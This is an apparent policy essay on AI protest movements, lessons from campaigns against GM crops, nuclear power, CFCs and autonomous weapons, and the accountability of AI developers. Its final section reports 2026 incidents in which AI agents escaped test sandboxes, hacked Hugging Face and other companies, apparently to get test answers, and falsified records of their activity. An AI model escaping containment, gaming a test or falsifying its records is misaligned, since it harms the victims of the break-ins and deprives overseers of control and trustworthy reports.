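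His prediction about takeover looks right so far. Protesters at the October walkout for a freeze on AI carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the invitation to London's December march, calls for democratic oversight and regulation. It mentions misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, but not extinction or loss of control. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with wider opposition to AI would be "overwhelmed" by passionate people who misunderstand the problem.

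"Takeover" is a loaded word, because a designer who marches over AI companies using her work without permission has her own cause and isn't taking anyone else's. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab points to the climate movement, in which groups with very different methods work together because they all want less warming. She thinks AI groups might do the same if they met regularly and agreed on an aim, though she isn't sure they could. PauseAI's American branch accepts people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposed solution. This should keep its demand stable, but it turns away people who want only better copyright law.

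In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht argues that senators listened to the ban's opponents because the opposition looked spontaneous. In his view, a politician who hears from 5,000 activists cares less about their votes than about the many other voters who may agree with them. If it turns out that a funder recruited the activists, he argues, their complaints are no longer evidence of what other voters think, and even people who would have complained anyway become easier to ignore.

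Opponents do accuse these campaigns of manufacturing public concern. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, mocked the September protests in San Francisco. But politicians can also judge public opinion by polls and ballot measures. The finding that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast comes from a random sample that no campaign group recruited, and real voters decided the ballot measures. Unions and churches also existed long before anyone funded campaigns about AI. The accusation could still hurt a new group with a single rich donor.

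People who want a movement reply mainly that quiet work by experts has not achieved enough. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers to share safety information, but President Trump rescinded it. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and has since delayed and softened parts of it. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI's American branch, told Transformer that some people in AI safety still treat certain companies as "good guys" although all the companies are in the same race. Companies may also engage in "safetywashing", using their safety research to look responsible while they carry on as before.

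The reversals show that gains without public support are easy to undo. They don't show that a movement would do better, since both approaches could fail. Insiders also built Britain's AI Security Institute, which still tests frontier models and which other countries have copied. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, prefers the example of the campaign against the slave trade, which combined parliamentary lobbying with mass support. That campaign took 20 years, from the founding of its main committee in 1787 to the law of 1807, which is far longer than most people worried about AI think they have.

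Leicht would rather have many narrow organisations, each speaking for people with a specific grievance. His example is Encode, a youth group that has campaigned for laws against sexual images of children. Artists could do the same for copyright and unions for jobs. The coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration is fairly close to this model, though it includes PauseAI and other groups he would avoid. His objections apply best to a new movement created by AI safety donors, and much less to teachers, congregations and towns that organise themselves. But narrow groups tend to win narrow laws, and a copyright rule won't prevent a loss of control over AI unless somebody connects the copyright campaign to that risk.

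### Disruptive tactics and violence

*The Activist's Dilemma*, a 2020 paper by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, tested whether radical protesters harm their own cause. In six experiments, about 3,400 people learned about either moderate protests or extreme ones, such as blocking a motorway or damaging property. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement, largely because participants felt they had less in common with the protesters. But participants also expected these tactics to attract more attention, so a group that needs both publicity and support has to trade one against the other.

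Moderate groups in a movement may gain from that publicity. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, blocked the M25 motorway around London for several days. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 British people before and after. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil had also become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, whose overall support rose from about 50% to 53%. The survey had no control group of people who had not heard about the protest, and a United Nations climate conference was in the news at the same time, so the protest may not have caused the whole rise.

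The two findings are compatible. A driver stuck on the M25 can come to dislike Just Stop Oil and find Friends of the Earth reasonable by comparison. Insulate Britain, which also blocked roads, was unpopular and said it had failed. But Transformer reports that, according to Social Change Lab, the protests made home insulation a much bigger issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes.

Leicht stresses that this only works if people can tell the groups apart. He doubts that they could with AI, because few people know the field and the same donors may fund both protesters and policy experts. The names are also easy to mix up. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law and is separate from Stop AI, but a legislator who reads about an arrest may not remember which group was involved.

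Most AI protesters have so far been cautious. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Someone can think that extinction is likely and also think that a barricade would lose more support than it gains, which is roughly what Feinberg and colleagues would predict. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that advocates don't believe their own warnings, as critics could conclude.

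Threats of violence are far more damaging. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat from an activist. WIRED reported that the person had previously been associated with Stop AI, and Transformer reported that he was said to be a senior member. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Threats frighten innocent staff and give companies good reason to treat peaceful protesters at their doors as a danger. Campaign groups can expel members who make threats, but they can't control a stranger who hears their warnings and acts alone.

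## Public pressure on earlier technologies

Nobody knows yet how the campaigns about AI will end, but campaigns against older technologies have left a record that historians can judge. Public pressure restrains a technology when companies, governments or customers use it less, later or more carefully than they otherwise would have. Restraint can take several forms:

- a ban, which ends a use of the technology
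- a delay, after which the technology goes ahead
- a safer design, which keeps the technology but removes some of its danger
- a move elsewhere, when the same work continues in another country or company

A move elsewhere can look like a ban to the people who campaigned for it, even if the danger to the world hasn't changed.

Campaigners can also easily get too much credit. Suppose a planned nuclear reactor has a 30% chance of cancellation without protests and a 50% chance with them. If the company cancels it after protests, they deserve about 40% of the credit, because (50 − 30) ÷ 50 = 0.4. Nobody can observe these probabilities for a real reactor, so historians compare it with similar places where campaigners had less success.

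### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". Although the disease had nothing to do with genetically modified (GM) crops, the news damaged trust in official advice about food just as these crops were arriving in Europe. Scientists alter the genes of GM crops to make them resist insects or weedkiller, for example. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) reports that opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece between 1996 and 1999.

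Campaigners pressured supermarkets. Iceland, a British chain, announced that it would stop using GM ingredients in its own-brand products, and nearly every large European chain soon did the same. Switching was fairly easy because the food industry already had suppliers of ordinary crops. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth also gave sympathetic governments scientific papers that helped them question applications to sell GM products, and these governments' requests for more data clogged the approval system.

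In June 1999, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to suspend new approvals of genetically modified (GM) products until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing them. *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006) states that the EU approved no GM products between October 1998 and May 2003, although it never formally decided to stop. A World Trade Organization panel later found that this amounted to a moratorium (USTR, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*).

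*Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) compares Britain with the United States, where a similar movement had a negligible impact. It attributes much of the difference to the structure of the food industry. Europe's supermarkets were large enough to dictate terms to their suppliers, but they competed fiercely on quality and feared losing customers. Campaigners also had allies in government, including Green parties. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* calls the result a rare achievement that depended on peculiar circumstances. *Go Mobilize*, a study of what AI protesters could learn from the case, found no GM protests in the late 1990s with tens of thousands of people, so the result did not depend on huge crowds.

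Avoiding GM food probably didn't make Europeans healthier. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones, though it acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect. The panel compared health data from North America, where people had eaten GM food for two decades, with data from Europe, where they hadn't, according to Agri-Pulse's *NAS study backs safety of GMO foods* (2016). Many campaigners also objected to corporate control of seeds, an objection that can't be tested with health data.

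Some of the biotechnology activity that Europe delayed went ahead in other countries. Farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and 185 million in 2016, almost none of it in Europe. *From Streets to Suites* found that protest led some German drug companies to shift investment away from biotechnology projects at home. But the campaign also discouraged some farmers outside the EU from planting GM crops, because they feared losing European customers.

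### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed a freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Relations between the two countries were getting worse, and talk in Washington of surviving a nuclear war frightened many people. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and voters in nine states backed a freeze that year. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution in favour of a freeze. Later that month it voted to release money for a new nuclear missile.

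In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest. President Reagan, who had seen it in advance, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent. Nuclear freeze campaigners had hoped the film would teach a different lesson. Surveys before and after the broadcast found that it changed few viewers' opinions on arms policy.

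The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a nuclear freeze, but in 1987 they signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. This probably made people safer, since some of those missiles could have reached their targets within minutes, leaving little time to recognise a false alarm. The world's nuclear stockpile has also fallen, from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000.

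The nuclear freeze campaign probably contributed to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Reagan told his secretary of state in 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. But he had disliked these weapons for years, and he was worried by reports that a NATO exercise had alarmed Soviet leaders. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, also wanted to spend less on the military. It is unlikely that American protesters would have got the treaty without him.

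### Nuclear power

Opposition to nuclear power began before any famous accident. In 1975 thousands of people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany, and the power company never built it. The accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011) then turned more people against the technology. Angela Merkel's government, which had extended the lives of Germany's reactors in 2010, suspended the extension within days of the Fukushima accident, amid large protests and with a state election approaching. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

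Economics explains much of the decline of nuclear power in the United States. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because construction costs had soared and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Opponents raised some of those costs through lawsuits and demands for stricter rules, so their influence is hard to separate from the economics. The accident also led regulators to improve safety by requiring better control rooms and operator training.

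Critics argue that opposition to nuclear power caused deaths by prolonging the use of coal. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that coal power in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power killed fewer than 0.1. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, generating that electricity from coal instead would kill about 200 more people a year.

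In 2019, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha applied similar reasoning to Germany's nuclear phase-out and estimated that it caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. At that rate, the phase-out would kill 4,000 people in less than four years, as many as a United Nations forum expected Chernobyl to kill among those most exposed to its radiation. Some estimates of Chernobyl's toll are several times higher, but the comparison would still be uncomfortable for opponents of nuclear power.

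The argument depends on what replaces the reactors. Germany was building a lot of wind and solar power, which kills very few people, but it could have used that power to replace coal plants before reactors. Opponents of nuclear power also worried about radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons, which the death estimates leave out. Even so, the German case is good evidence that public pressure can make people less safe. The public hears about a nuclear accident for months but is less likely to notice deaths from coal smoke, because they look like ordinary heart and lung disease.

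### CFC sprays

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the gases that pushed deodorant and hairspray out of their cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had observed any damage yet, but environmental groups publicised the warning, and many Americans switched to roll-ons and pump sprays. In 1975 S.C. Johnson, a large maker of household sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs. The US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

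Giving up CFC sprays cost consumers almost nothing, and the replacement gases were often cheaper for manufacturers. But shoppers could not easily avoid the CFCs used in refrigerators, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. As these uses grew, world CFC production rose again in the 1980s.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had come to support international limits, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. The US government also had a strong reason to sign. By one estimate, following the treaty would have brought Americans about $3.5 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country had joined.

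Consumers therefore deserve more credit for the early ban on sprays than for the treaty. Still, the ban gained time and gave American companies a reason to want the same rules for foreign competitors. This case has the clearest benefit of any discussed here. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty, as later strengthened, will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

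### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. A group of nonprofits launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, when such weapons were still mostly hypothetical and had not caused a disaster that prompted the campaign. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries. In a 2018 poll, 61% of adults across 26 countries opposed their use.

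In November 2026, Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of supporters. That count includes states that are only open to negotiating, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the UN conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's report from Geneva, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a text by 2028 and decide afterwards whether it would be binding.

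The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", but Brazil's ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). After thirteen years, the campaign has put the issue on most governments' agendas, but it has not stopped the countries with the most advanced weapons from developing them.

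Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as opponents of landmines did. Their 1997 treaty banned landmines, although the United States, Russia and China did not join. Such a treaty can set a norm that even countries outside it are embarrassed to break, but norms can weaken when people feel threatened. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several European countries near Russia left the landmine treaty.

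Pressure on one company worked faster, but the result didn't last. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. Waging Nonviolence cites this as an example of what coordinated dissent can do. But other companies took over the work, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

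### Focusing events and two digital laws

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, uncommon and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, adds that the harm falls on a particular place or group. The event may also reveal the possibility of greater harm later. A focusing event seldom produces a policy by itself, but it can give people who already have a proposal the chance to get it passed.

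Molly Russell, a fourteen-year-old from London, took her own life in November 2017. In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 2,100 Instagram posts related to depression, self-harm or suicide. Her death drew wide attention only in January 2019, when her father, Ian Russell, spoke about it publicly. Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm within weeks, and the government published plans for a new regulator that April. In 2022 a coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023.

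The Act covers much more than the harm that made it urgent, including fraud, terrorism and the sexual abuse of children, and the regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ian Russell's campaign probably made the law stronger and harder to abandon, but the idea came earlier. The British government had started consulting on internet safety the month before Molly died, and had promised a law before her father spoke out. It is too early to say how many children the Act has protected, and Russell has criticised the regulator for enforcing it too timidly.

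California's legislature passed a privacy law under the threat of a ballot initiative. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, spent about $3 million on the initiative, which would have given people more control over their personal data. In March 2018, while his campaign was collecting signatures, news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. More than 600,000 people signed the petition. Mactaggart offered to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June, and the governor signed one that day.

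Technology companies disliked the bill but preferred it to the initiative, because legislators can change their own law much more easily than one passed by voters. The law lets Californians see the data that companies hold on them, have it deleted and stop its sale. Many people never use these rights, so the gain in safety is uncertain. One rich man paid for the campaign, so it is debatable how far this was public pressure, though the initiative would not have threatened the companies if they had expected voters to reject it.

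Even a very large disaster doesn't always bring reform, as COVID-19 showed. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. The US Congress never set up a national commission like the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it didn't fund most of a $65 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics. More than half of US states passed laws that limited the powers of health officials. Countries did adopt a pandemic agreement in 2025, but they left its most disputed part, on sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them, for later talks.

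This may be partly because the harm was spread across the whole world and several years. People also disagreed about whom to blame, and some thought the restrictions had done more damage than the disease. An AI disaster could divide people in the same way. If a model helped a terrorist make a weapon, some would blame the developer, others the terrorist, and others whoever had failed to guard the ingredients.

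The Hugging Face break-in was sudden and unusual and suggested that worse could follow, but few people noticed it, and most could not picture any victims. Waging Nonviolence argues that such events mainly strengthen existing movements, as Chernobyl strengthened the opposition to nuclear power. Campaigners who expect an AI disaster to change minds would therefore benefit from having an organisation and a draft law ready beforehand.

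### How AI compares

The conditions that helped or hindered earlier campaigns differ a great deal from one technology to another:

| Technology | Visible harm | Substitute | Commercial value | Military value | Scientists on the danger | Producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops | none | ordinary crops | moderate | none | mostly thought it small | a few seed companies |
| Nuclear weapons | two destroyed cities | conventional weapons, in part | low | very high | agreed it was grave | a few governments |
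| Nuclear power | rare accidents | coal, gas, later wind and solar | high | some | divided | many utilities |
| CFC sprays | none until 1985 | pumps and other gases | low | none | agreed after early doubts | a few chemical companies |
| Autonomous weapons | scattered reports | weapons under human control | moderate | high | divided | many governments and companies |
| Social media and personal data | deaths, leaked data | safer settings | very high | low | divided | a few large platforms |
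| Frontier AI | fraud, suicides, break-ins, but no catastrophe | older and narrower AI, in part | very high | high | divided | a few companies |

The small number of frontier developers is encouraging for campaigners, because a government can inspect five companies much more easily than 5,000. It also means each company has a lot of money to defend itself. *Go Mobilize* puts the value of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, at more than $25 billion in the late 1990s, or $47 billion in 2023 prices. Anthropic's planned listing could value the company at about forty times as much.

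In 2023, *Go Mobilize* described it as reassuring that AI companies were probably spending no more on lobbying than biotechnology companies had. The comparison is no longer reassuring, because American biotechnology companies spent about $140 million on lobbying over five years, whereas Leading the Future alone started with more than $100 million.

Substitutes are harder to find for AI than they were for aerosol sprays. DuPont could accept limits on CFCs because it had something else to sell. *Go Mobilize* points out that a pause in training new models would let people keep the ones they already use, so most customers would lose little at first. But the developers' investors are paying for future models and would have no substitute for them, and neither would a patient hoping for a cure that only a better model could find.

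A technology's military value may matter most to whether public pressure succeeds. The campaign against autonomous weapons had wide public support and the backing of most governments, but it failed to secure a treaty because Russia and the United States opposed one. Europe's campaigners against GM crops faced no such obstacle because the crops had no military importance. They also didn't need a worldwide agreement, because each government could obstruct approvals in the EU. *Go Mobilize* suggests that the United States could likewise pause AI alone for a while because it controls advanced chips. This would work only until other countries caught up.

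The digital laws are more encouraging because they bind some of the richest companies in the world. But they regulate how those companies treat their users and don't stop them from building anything. If AI follows the same pattern, the public will find it easier to win safety requirements than a halt to development.

### Whether the analogies mislead

Some people think these comparisons give false hope. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that technologies useful across the whole economy, such as electricity and the printing press, almost always spread. The Ottoman Empire resisted printing for centuries but eventually adopted it. On this view, CFC sprays are the wrong comparison because societies can do without them but can't do without technology that makes their rivals richer and stronger. People who look for precedents may also pick the successes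 and overlook the many protests that achieved nothing.

CFCs, reactors and nuclear weapons had been in use for years before campaigners restrained them, and people could still change course after the damage from these technologies. They might not be able to after losing control of AI. AI is also easier to copy, since a stolen model can be on a thousand computers the same day, while someone who steals a reactor design still has to build the reactor.

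One reply is that a technology can be delayed even if it eventually spreads. Ten years is a short time in human history, but it could be enough to work out how to keep AI under control. Electricity is also a poor guide to how hard AI is to slow down, because early electrical inventors needed little more than workshops, while frontier AI needs enormous data centres and scarce chips. In that respect AI is closer to nuclear weapons, which some countries have given up. Sweden could probably have built a bomb by the 1960s but abandoned its programme, partly because of public opposition, the cost, and doubts about whether a small arsenal would protect the country.

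People have also stopped research before it did any harm, as the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did for several months with recombinant DNA. In 2021, Harvard scientists planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment for an experiment on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected together with environmental groups. The project's advisory committee called off the flight, and Harvard later ended the project. But this was a small university project with no investors and no military interest in the results.

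Each of these replies addresses only one of the obstacles. Sweden gave up a weapon with great military value but little commercial value, and the supermarkets gave up ingredients with no military value. None of the campaigns above stopped a technology that was both as profitable as AI and as attractive to armed forces, so a campaign to halt AI would have to do something new. A campaign for inspections or safer design could use methods that worked against nuclear accidents and social media companies.

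## Accountability of AI developers to the public

Inspections and safety rules achieve little unless somebody can make a company answer for breaking them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship that has, in condensed form, five parts:

1. an actor, such as a company
2. a forum, meaning the person or body that the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist
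3. a duty on the actor to explain and justify its conduct to the forum
4. a judgement, which the forum reaches after asking questions
5. possible consequences for the actor, from a fine to a ruined reputation

The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman can expose bad conduct and leave parliament to act on it. But some consequence must be possible. Otherwise, in Bovens's view, the actor is merely volunteering information.

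People often say "accountability" when they mean transparency, responsibility or liability. Suppose an AI system leaks the records of a hospital's patients. The developer is being transparent if it publishes a report about the leak. An engineer shows responsibility if she works to limit the damage because she feels she ought to. If the developer pays for the hospital's losses in a confidential settlement, it has met its liability without explaining anything to the patients. The developer is accountable if a privacy regulator can demand an explanation, question the developer about it, and impose a fine if the answer isn't good enough.

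Accountability also concerns what someone has already done, whereas a citizens' assembly advises on what to do next. Millions of people can't question a chief executive together, so the public relies on regulators, courts, legislators and journalists to do it.

### Safety policies and disclosure laws

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised governments that they would publish policies for handling severe risks. The public could read these policies, but nobody had the right to question the companies about them or to penalise them for breaking their promise.

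California made some of this compulsory with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026. Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They must also report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and a developer that doesn't follow its own framework is in violation.

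According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 only requires developers to describe whether and how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't publish them but must issue an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Developers therefore must explain themselves and may face consequences, but no official is responsible for regularly judging whether their explanations are true.

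*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later laws. Two other states have followed. New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

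The EU has stronger powers. Developers can show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act by following its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. The EU's system has all five parts of accountability, at least formally. But developers send their explanations mainly to the Commission's AI Office, so the public has to trust officials to read them critically.

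President Trump wants to stop states from making their own AI rules. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still listed California's laws among its targets in November. A presidential order can't cancel a state law; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. California's SB 53 was still in force in mid-November. Trump has also laid out a framework for AI companies to regulate themselves, and *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that they had begun to adopt it by October. Under self-regulation, each company judges its own conduct instead of answering to an independent body.

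### Whistleblowers

Employees can often tell whether a company follows its published safety policy. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had made departing staff risk losing shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. It dropped the practice after journalists reported on it.

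The signatories asked companies to give up such agreements, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them came from legal conduct.

SB 53 partly fills that gap. It protects covered employees who warn the authorities or their managers of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But late amendments narrowed the protection to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, as Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who works on advertising and discovers a cover-up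 would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected lawbreaking. Neither law clearly protects someone who reports a legal but dangerous practice to a newspaper.

Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. Whistleblowers can give a regulator or court the facts it needs, but they can't make it investigate.

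### Scorecards, trackers and databases

The Future of Life Institute grades frontier developers in its *AI Safety Index*. The latest edition covers nine companies and warns that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The grades are public, so a bad one can embarrass a company. But companies have no duty to answer the institute's questions, and because the institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, a company with a poor grade can accuse it of bias.

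Other groups track whether companies keep their promises. The Midas Project, an American watchdog, records changes that companies make to their safety policies, including unannounced ones. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disagreed with this reading of the framework. The Midas Project could not sue over the alleged violation, because only the attorney general can enforce the law in court.

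The AI Incident Database has collected reports of harm from AI since 2020, mostly from the news. Researchers can use it to find patterns, such as repeated failures in one kind of system. It is much less useful for counting how often models escape control during tests, because journalists can't report tests they haven't heard about. Aviation investigators have a better record because the law requires airlines to report accidents and serious incidents.

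### The letter to Google DeepMind

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests, and journalists and AI policy researchers noticed. Google published a short report three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April, which mentioned outside testers but didn't name them. It later emerged that the British government's AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release.

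That August, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. The politicians who signed it asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set deadlines for safety reports, and name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model. The definition of deployment mattered because Google had called the March version "experimental" and could argue that the real release came later.

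Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The wording of the Seoul promises makes this hard to refute. Companies had agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how governments were involved "if at all". Releasing a model for public use months before explaining who had tested it clearly went against the purpose of those promises, but Google could argue that it didn't break them.

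The politicians acted as a forum, since they asked questions and passed judgement. But the company had no duty to answer an open letter, and it risked only bad publicity. A parliamentary committee could have summoned executives to give evidence. The institute got early access to Google's next major model, though the letter may not have been the reason.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a computing environment that should have been closed off from the internet. About 700 AI agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

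Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If the agents had attacked a company with poor security monitoring, perhaps nobody would have found out. The public then learned the story in stages:

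| 2026 | What the public learned | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | the agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI |
| 24 July | OpenAI had reportedly not noticed for a week | Reuters, from unnamed sources |
| late August | the agents had left each other messages and falsified records of their activity | OpenAI and two research groups it had invited |
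| September | OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in May | Reuters |
| 16 November | OpenAI had allegedly admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators, but had made only 27 public | California's attorney general |

OpenAI limited the scope of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public could learn a great deal about the agents from their report, but very little about the company's decisions.

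Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. In July, KQED had cautioned that silence from Meta and Google didn't mean nothing had happened there. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into an outside company, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, Google confirmed three break-ins, which The Indian Express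 reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

#### Why the law didn't require a report

OpenAI arguably didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack, even though it seems like the kind of event a frontier AI law should cover. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written by two lawyers, explains why. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

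Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition the hardest to meet. They were also unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide. On 10 August a state official told California legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold". METR's finding about falsified records came out later that month, so the evidence of deception is stronger now than when the official spoke. This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main criticism, which is that reports are meant to inform the state, but these laws require a company to report only if it already has evidence that an investigation would normally produce.

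Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. The bill would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind it "hypothetical".

#### What followed

In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, sent OpenAI a letter demanding an explanation. The letter relied on press reports, including one from Reuters. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, and California served one on 30 September. The subpoenas legally required OpenAI to provide evidence in response to questions it hadn't chosen.

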